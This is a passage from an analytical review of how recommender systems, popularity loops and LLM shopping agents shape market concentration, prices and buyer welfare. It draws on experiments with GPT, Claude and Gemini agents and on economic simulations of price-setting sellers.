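Agents can favour well-known options even without popularity data. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose between pairs of Facebook pages that a user already followed, 50 times for each of 1,000 users. It chose the more widely followed pages more often than chance would predict. The effect was small, and smaller when the model had a description of the user.

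The effect was much larger in a second study, in which 348 people and their agents chose from catalogues of 150 films, books or podcasts. Agents with no information about the person chose items that were far more popular than those the person chose. Agents with a personal summary chose items that were less popular than the person's choices, but from a narrower range for each person. Personal information may therefore prevent a market from concentrating on a few products while making each user's own choices more alike.

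Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, give reasons to expect agents to buy similar products. Models tend to reproduce average patterns in their training data, and the leading models learn from largely overlapping data by similar methods. But different user profiles can make agents' choices more varied. The results from Matz and colleagues fit both expectations.

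### Review counts and badges

A popularity loop can work through agents only if they respond to something that rises with sales. Review counts rise with sales, and they clearly affected what the agents bought in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop. In a further 500 trials per category, the researchers randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts, badges and positions, so each effect is causal.

In their statistical model, the chance of choosing a product is proportional to its number of reviews raised to a power. If reviews accumulate in proportion to sales, this power is the amplification exponent β. The table gives its value for each agent. The next two columns show what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

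| Agent | β for review counts | Chance after reviews double | Chance with an "Overall Pick" badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 13% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 14% | 43% |

All three exponents are below 1. According to the theory for markets in which every purchase responds to both popularity and quality, review counts alone would therefore magnify differences in appeal but not cause lock-in. If one of two products were 10% more appealing than the other, it would end up with 54% of sales among agents based on Claude Sonnet 4, 55% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 59% with GPT-4.1, regardless of which product sold more at first.

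Badges could change this result. "Overall Pick" is an endorsement by the shop, and Allouah and colleagues assigned it at random. If a shop instead gave it to whichever product had sold more, early sales would decide which product led, and the response curve would jump at 50%, as it does under the best-seller rule. For two otherwise identical products, the estimated effects of the badge and of review counts together give the leader a stable share of 86% with Claude Sonnet 4, 96% with GPT-4.1 and 98% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

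Such a lead would not be hard to break, because the agents react strongly to ratings. An extra 0.1 stars raises a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 15% and 20%. The badge is estimated to have the same effect as an extra 0.10 stars for GPT-4.1, 0.22 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a rival whose average rating is higher by more than that would overtake the leader. Unlike the number of reviews, the average rating doesn't automatically rise with sales.

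These calculations go beyond what the experiment tested. No purchase in the mock shop affected what the next agent saw. The review counts mostly varied by a factor of less than three in either direction, while a real market leader can have a thousand times as many reviews as a newcomer. The three models are also no longer current, and their successors may weigh the signals differently.

Sorting a shop's page by sales would give best-sellers a further advantage, because all three agents favoured products in the top row, though the column they favoured varied. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't remove the effect, and neither did replacing the web page with a plain text list. A "Sponsored" label reduced a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 8% or 9%, but the position that an advertiser buys could still outweigh that reduction.

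*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that another set of experiments, ABxLab, also found large and predictable shifts in agents' choices after changes to prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive messages. It also cites a test on 31,865 real shopping sessions in which the best model without special training predicted the shopper's next action only 12% of the time. Agents' reactions to such signals are therefore not a reliable guide to how people react.

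### Music Lab with language models

Hashemi and colleagues reran Music Lab with AI agents instead of people. They tested 13 language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each in its own set of 17 worlds. In one world, 1,440 agents saw no popularity data. In eight others, each with 720 agents, the agents saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. Another eight worlds also sorted the songs by that number. Every agent had a different persona with its own favourite genres.

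The 48 songs were new, and the agents received only titles and lyrics. Each agent took its turn as follows:

1. It read the 48 titles and picked four.
2. It read the lyrics of those four songs.
3. It decided for each one whether to recommend it.
4. Its recommendations raised the counts that the next agent saw.

Popularity could therefore affect a song twice, first when agents chose what to read and again when they judged it.

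Random halves of a world without counts produced almost the same market shares, whereas different songs won in different worlds when counts were shown. Models that do not reason step by step before answering were more than twice as unpredictable as the people in Music Lab, while reasoning models were slightly more unpredictable than people on average. Three of the reasoning models were a little more predictable than people when the songs appeared in order of popularity.

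For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' recommendations in the sorted worlds predicted later popularity better than the songs' own appeal did. Early leads showed little sign of fading. People's later downloads had moved closer to their independent tastes in 15 of 16 worlds, but the agents' later recommendations moved closer to theirs in some worlds and further away in others. The average change in the sorted worlds was close to zero.

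These comparisons with people are rough, because people heard real songs and chose how many to try. The comparison between worlds of the same model doesn't have this weakness, and it is good evidence that agents can create arbitrary winners through a popularity loop, at least for as long as the experiment lasted.

Popularity mattered a lot in the song experiment but little in the freight market, likely because the song agents had less information about their options. The freight agents could compare prices, ratings and capacities, whereas the song agents had to choose four out of 48 unfamiliar titles with only the counts as a sign of quality. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four, the worlds differed less, though the main pattern remained. Popularity may therefore matter less to an agent buying a washing machine from a detailed listing than to one picking a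 novel by an unknown author.

More capable models also tended to herd less. Across the 13 models, the correlation between a general intelligence score and the distance from independent choices was −0.85 in the sorted worlds. Hashemi and colleagues expect future models to herd less on tasks this simple, but they warn that harder tasks, or agents that talk to each other, could have the opposite effect.

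### What delegation does to the following probability

If a buyer always accepts the agent's choice, every purchase follows a recommendation, and α appears to be 1. In the earlier theory, this was the case in which early sales could decide the outcome forever. But that theory assumed recommendations depend on past sales, and an agent may base its choice on something else.

It is more accurate to treat the agent as a new kind of buyer. It has a judgement of its own, which plays the part of taste, and it follows popularity signals in some fraction of its purchases. Let d be the fraction of purchases that people delegate, a the agents' following probability and α the following probability of people who still choose for themselves. The whole market then has a following probability of

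(1 − d)α + da.

Delegation strengthens the loop only if a is greater than α. It also changes the unaided share to an average of people's taste and the agents' judgement, weighted by how many purchases depend on each.

The next table applies this to a product that 30% of people would choose unaided but that agents would choose 70% of the time on their own judgement. In this example, people follow popularity in 20% of their purchases, and popularity signals are proportional to past sales (β = 1).

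| Purchases delegated | Agents' following probability | Following probability of the whole market | Product's long-run share | Growth in the record that halves an early lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% | 30% | 2.4 times |
| 60% | 10% | 14% | 55% | 2.2 times |
| 60% | 90% | 62% | 36% | 6.2 times |
| All | 90% | 90% | 70% | 1,024 times |

In the second row, delegation nearly doubles the product's share, even though the loop becomes weaker, because the agents favor the product more than people do. In the third row, the agents mostly copy past sales, which include many purchases by people, so the long-run share stays closer to people's taste but an early lead takes longer to fade. If people delegate everything to such agents, as in the last row, their taste no longer has any influence, and an early lead can last for as long as the shop exists.

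By contrast, the agent in Guo and colleagues' model has accurate information about what each buyer wants and selects the best product for that buyer at current prices. It does not need popularity signals, so a is zero and the agents' judgement matches the buyers' own. Delegation would then weaken the loop without favouring any product for other reasons.

When buyers reject some of an agent's suggestions, their own tastes also influence what sells. None of these experiments measured how often people do that, or what fraction of real purchases they delegate. Guo and colleagues cite a nearly eightfold increase in visits to U.S. retail websites from AI tools between the 2024 and 2025 holiday seasons, but the starting level was low, and the figure counts visits rather than delegated purchases.

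## How do sellers' prices change the outcome, and do buyers gain?

In the most detailed simulation with price-setting sellers, recommendations concentrate sales and raise prices, but buyers usually still gain a little because they find products that suit them better with less searching. The feedback loop contributes only a small part of these effects. The results can be quite different if the recommender takes prices into account, as many real ones do.

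### What fixed prices leave out

The earlier models treat a product's unaided share b as constant. In a real market, b falls when the seller charges more and rises when a rival does. Recommendations based on past sales delay the effect of such changes.

Suppose a product costs $6 to make, sells for $10 and has 60% of sales. Half of purchases follow recommendations made in proportion to past sales (α = 0.5). The seller raises the price to $10.60, which lowers the product's share of the other purchases (b) from 60% to 50%. Recommendations still reflect sales at the old price, so the product's chance of the next sale falls only to 55%, and the seller's profit per 100 purchases in the market rises from $240 to $253. As the product's share of recorded sales declines, profit falls towards $230. If the recommender counts all past sales, the higher price stays more profitable until the record has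 grown more than fivefold. If it counts only the last 1,000 purchases, the higher price stays more profitable for only about 900 purchases, so the seller loses the gain from a price increase much sooner when the recommender's memory is short.

The loop also gives a newcomer a reason to cut its price. With a limited memory, each extra sale leads to α/(1 − α) further sales on average, which is one at α = 0.5 and nine at α = 0.9. If later sales earn $4 each, the newcomer can lose up to $4 on the extra sale at α = 0.5, or $36 at α = 0.9, and still break even. In practice it can afford to lose less, because customers who would have bought anyway also pay the lower price.

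These calculations assume that people who follow recommendations ignore the price. Under the best-seller rule, this means that once more than half of purchases follow recommendations, the leading product keeps its lead at any price, even if nobody would buy it without a recommendation. That is absurd, so a model with prices has to let buyers reject a recommendation.

### A market with searching buyers

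Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithmic Recommendation and Competition*, simulate such a market. In an earlier review, Calvano and colleagues illustrate the idea with people who want a travel guide to California. Some want adventure and others want restaurants, and some guides are simply better researched than others. The simulation has six steps:

1. The researchers create products with various characteristics and buyers with various tastes. Buyers know their own tastes but not the products.
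2. They fill in about 1.2% of a table of buyers' ratings, with some random error. In a catalogue of 800 products, this would be about ten ratings per buyer.
3. A collaborative filter based on matrix factorisation predicts the missing ratings.
4. Each buyer gets one recommendation, the product with the best predicted match.
5. The buyer either takes it or inspects other products in random order, at a fixed cost for each, and stops when further searching is no longer worth the cost.
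6. Sellers set prices, knowing how recommendations affect demand. The prices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no seller could earn more by changing only its own price.

In the comparison market, the same buyers search without a recommendation. In this model, the researchers choose the search cost so that a certain fraction of buyers accept the recommendation, rather than directly assuming the probability α of following it.

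The researchers first leave out step 6, as on a subscription service where individual titles have no price. The next table shows how recommendations then change the market when products differ mainly in style, so that buyers disagree about which is best, and when they differ mainly in quality. "Central" products have broad appeal, and "peripheral" ones suit unusual tastes.

| Change compared with unaided search | Mainly style | Mixed | Mainly quality |
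|---|---|---|---|
| HHI | +100% | +215% | +153% |
| Market share of central products | +21% | +141% | +72% |
| Market share of peripheral products | −21% | −16% | −38% |
| Buyers' surplus | +1.2% | +2.7% | +5.8% |

Surplus is the value buyers get from their purchases, minus what they pay and the cost of searching. The increases in the HHI are large, but they leave the market far from a monopoly. If 25 products sold equally, a 215% increase would make the market as concentrated as one in which eight products sold equally.

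### Why prices rise

When sellers set prices and products differ mainly in style, the average price is 15% higher with recommendations than without them. The difference falls to 7% as quality becomes more important. These higher prices take away most of what buyers gain from better matches. Buyers end up with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 4%, depending on the search cost and the number of products, and losses occur mainly when products differ in style. The latest summary of this research, *AI, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition* (Calvano, 2026), again reports higher concentration and prices, with a likely net gain for buyers.

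Prices are higher partly because the recommender sends each seller buyers who particularly like its product. A simplified example with one seller, no production costs and 100 visitors shows how this can help or hurt buyers. The maximum prices visitors will pay are spread evenly over the range in the first column.

| Visitors' maximum prices | Most profitable price | Buyers | Total surplus of buyers |
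|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $20 (random visitors) | $10 | 50 | $250 |
| $12 to $20 (fairly good recommender) | $12 | 100 | $400 |
| $18 to $20 (very accurate recommender) | $18 | 100 | $100 |

With the fairly good recommender, the price rises by 20%, but buyers gain because more of them find something they want. The very accurate one leaves them worse off than random search, since the seller can charge nearly what the product is worth to everyone who sees it. In the full simulation, Calzolari and colleagues similarly found that more data at first raises buyers' surplus through better matches, but beyond some point higher prices outweigh this benefit.

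Competition also weakens because the recommender has already sent other buyers to other products. A seller that cuts its price wins few of those buyers because they never see the offer. The model probably exaggerates this effect. In the model, buyers learn a product's price only when they inspect it, and the recommender ignores prices, so a lower price doesn't bring a product more visitors.

The direction of the price effect is less certain than the increase in concentration. An early version of *Product Recommendations and Market Concentration* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2022) found significantly lower prices with a recommender. In that version, 100 users always accepted the recommendation, while unaided users sampled one product per round at no cost. The recommender underestimated how much products and tastes differed, which made products look like closer substitutes and intensified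 competition. Concentration rose in both this version and the later one.

### How much the feedback loop adds

The same research separates the effect of the feedback loop from the effect of recommendations themselves. The 2022 version compared two cases that differed only in whether the recommender influenced its own training data. In both, the system received one new rating from each user in each of 100 rounds. The rating was for a random product in the case with outside data, and for the product the system had just recommended in the case with self-generated data.

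Most of the increase in concentration appeared when the system used outside data. Using data generated through its own recommendations increased concentration slightly more and hardly affected prices. The 2025 version confirms this with a larger dataset. In that version, the system starts with a few random ratings per user and collects the rest from users who follow its recommendations. This feedback loop again has a minor effect on concentration, slightly lowers prices and leaves buyers' surplus nearly the same.

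The main cause of concentration is therefore error in the recommender's estimates. With few ratings, the recommender overestimates how much almost everyone will like some products and recommends them too often. When products differed only in style, different products won in different runs of the 2022 simulation, but the winners tended to stay the same within a run. This also happened with outside data, so a few lucky ratings can produce an accidental winner without a feedback loop.

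This seems to contradict the urn models, in which the loop alone can create a winner. The results probably differ because this recommender learns from ratings instead of sales. If it recommends a mediocre travel guide too often, disappointed buyers give the guide low ratings, and its predicted rating falls. In an urn model, every sale counts in the product's favour, even if the buyer regrets it. The result therefore applies best to services that collect honest ratings, and less to a shop that ranks products by sales. The 2025 simulation also stops when the table of ratings is about 1.2% full, which leaves little time for a slow process to develop.

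### When the ranking depends on price

Many marketplaces reward low prices with better placement, which restores the incentive that the previous model removes. In *Entry Into Two-Sided Markets Shaped By Platform-Guided Search*, Lee and Musolff (2023) estimate from Amazon data that recommendations have a price elasticity of −20, so an offer that raises its price by 1% loses about 20% of its recommendations. They also estimate that 34% of consumers consider only recommended offers.

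Together, these effects change the price elasticity of demand from −8 to −11. By a standard economic rule, the most profitable markup, as a fraction of the price, is 1 divided by the size of the elasticity. A seller with a cost of $10 would therefore charge $11.43 without recommendations and $11 with them. The leader can't raise its price much without losing the recommendations that keep it in the lead.

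Ichihashi and Smolin, in *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations*, ask which algorithm would be best for buyers if it could use both the price and how much each buyer values the product. They find that it should bias its recommendations to push sellers towards lower prices. An algorithm that recommended the best deal at current prices would put less pressure on sellers to lower them.

Rewarding low prices can also backfire, according to a theoretical model by Li, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets*. In their model, a seller's markup in dollars is

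1 / (w + h),

where w is the proportion of visits lost per extra dollar and h is the proportion of visitors who would have bought but are put off by that dollar. Suppose that w is zero and h is 0.1, which gives a markup of $10. If the platform starts to reward low prices and w rises to 0.02, the markup falls to $8.33, as intended.

But the reward may also direct visits away from expensive products that offer better service or a better match. Buyers then expect less from further searching and are quicker to accept what they find. If h falls to 0.07 as a result, the markup rises to $11.11, above its original level. Li and colleagues prove that every price in the market can rise in this way when products differ enough in quality. When products are identical, the reward lowers prices.

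The average price paid is a poor measure of competition because it also depends on which products people buy. Suppose a basic product falls from $10 to $9 and a better one from $20 to $19, while recommendations raise the better one's share of sales from 20% to 40%. The average price paid rises from $12 to $13, although both products are cheaper.

The platform's goal also matters, especially when sellers use pricing software that learns by trial and error. Such software can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (Xu, 2023) simulated this using a model of consumers estimated from real data. In the simulations, a recommender designed to maximise the platform's revenue made the collusion worse, while one designed to maximise buyers' utility encouraged competition. Recommending more products at once reduced the system's influence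 on prices.

### When is a dominant product good for buyers?

A dominant product is good for buyers if it suits most of them and they would have had trouble finding it on their own. The urn models can't show this benefit because they assume that people who ignore recommendations choose according to their true tastes. In the model of Calvano and colleagues, buyers without recommendations know little about the products and often settle for a poor match.

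Suppose product A is the best choice for 70% of buyers and B for the other 30%. If the system recommends A to everyone, 30% of those who follow get the wrong product. Followers still benefit as a group if more than 30% of them would have chosen wrongly on their own. If a few early sales lead the system to recommend B instead, 70% of followers get the wrong product, compared with 50% if they chose at random. In a catalogue of 100 products, even a product that leads by accident might suit more people than a random choice would. The loss is then the difference between this leader and the better product that buyers never discovered.

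Sales figures alone can't distinguish these cases. *An Economic Analysis of Product Recommendation* likewise shows that recommending by observed sales or prices doesn't guarantee the best outcome if a platform can't tell which type of product it is recommending. Satisfaction ratings from people who bought the product without a recommendation would be more informative.

Even when a recommendation matches buyers with a suitable product, higher prices can leave them worse off. *The paradox of platform recommendations* (Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay, 2025) analyses a market with two sellers, where some potential customers see only one of them. Recommending the second product adds competition, which pushes the price down. It also helps buyers judge the first product, since similar products have similar features, and this pushes the price up because people will pay more when they feel surer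 about a purchase. Buyers gain in mature mass markets, where the added competition matters most, but lose in young niche markets, where the price rises. The platform, which earns a percentage of sales, often has a stronger incentive to recommend in the markets where buyers lose.

Ending personalised recommendations doesn't seem to help buyers either. Calvano and colleagues found that making a platform recommend the same products to everyone would lower prices but match buyers with products so much less well that buyers would lose overall. The EU's Digital Services Act only requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that isn't based on profiling.

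Buyers also lose if the platform recommends a product because that product earns the platform more. In the simulation by Calzolari and colleagues, the favoured seller lowers its price to keep customers who like its product less, and its rivals cut theirs in response. But buyers lose more from the poorer matches than they gain from the lower prices. The platform profits most by steering no more than 32% of users to the favoured product, because the price competition eventually hurts the favoured seller too. Calvano concludes that the practice is more likely to drive rivals out than to exploit buyers directly.

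The simulation doesn't include sellers leaving the market, so its estimate of buyers' surplus leaves out what buyers lose when products disappear. Suppose a specialist publisher sells 1,000 guides at $20, with a cost of $15 per copy and fixed costs of $4,500, for a profit of $500. If recommendations reduce its sales by 20%, it makes a loss of $500 and may close, and its most loyal readers lose the guide that suited them best. If it can charge $21 without losing more customers, it makes a profit of $300 and survives. Higher prices can therefore keep more products on the market, but readers pay more for them.

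### How sellers adapt

Sellers can also change what they offer. *AI orchestrator* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic Management Journal*) studied a food-sharing platform that switched from recommending food by location to recommending it by popularity, and later by personal taste. The study used more than 1.7 million observations to measure how sellers responded to each change.

| New system | Sellers' offerings | Revenue |
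|---|---|---|
| Popularity-based | Concentrated on a few | Fell for the top sellers, rose for small ones |
| Personalised | More new products | Rose most for the top sellers |

Two features of this market may explain why the effect on revenue is the opposite of what a simple popularity loop would produce. According to *The Algorithm Doesn’t Recommend*, a newsletter summary of the paper, the popularity-based system favoured highly rated food, which isn't necessarily food that has sold well, so a small seller with excellent ratings could rise in the ranking. New dishes had no ratings yet, which gave sellers a reason to stick to their best existing ones. Capacity probably mattered too, because a popular cook, like the favourite firm in the freight market, can't serve everyone. *All that Glitters is not Gold*, an earlier conference version by Tong, Zhang and colleagues, attributes the revenue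 effects partly to limits on how much sellers could supply.

Sales can therefore become more equal between sellers while each seller's range becomes narrower. The conference paper also found that the personalised system encouraged variety but may have reduced quality. Buyers' gains depend on these product changes, which simulations with a fixed catalogue can't capture.

The UK stopped Amazon's recommendation algorithm from favouring the company's own offers. *Platform Recommendation Algorithms, Niche Market Entry, and Quality Competition* (Cai, Han and Gu, 2025) measures the effect on niche markets by comparing how affected and unaffected markets changed over the same period. According to MSI's summary of the study, *Does Regulating Platform Recommendation Algorithms Help Sellers and Buyers?*, the rule increased price competition, but mainly in niches with lower-rated products. Variety, purchases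 and average ratings all fell, so buyers did not get a better selection despite fairer access to recommendations and lower prices in some niches.
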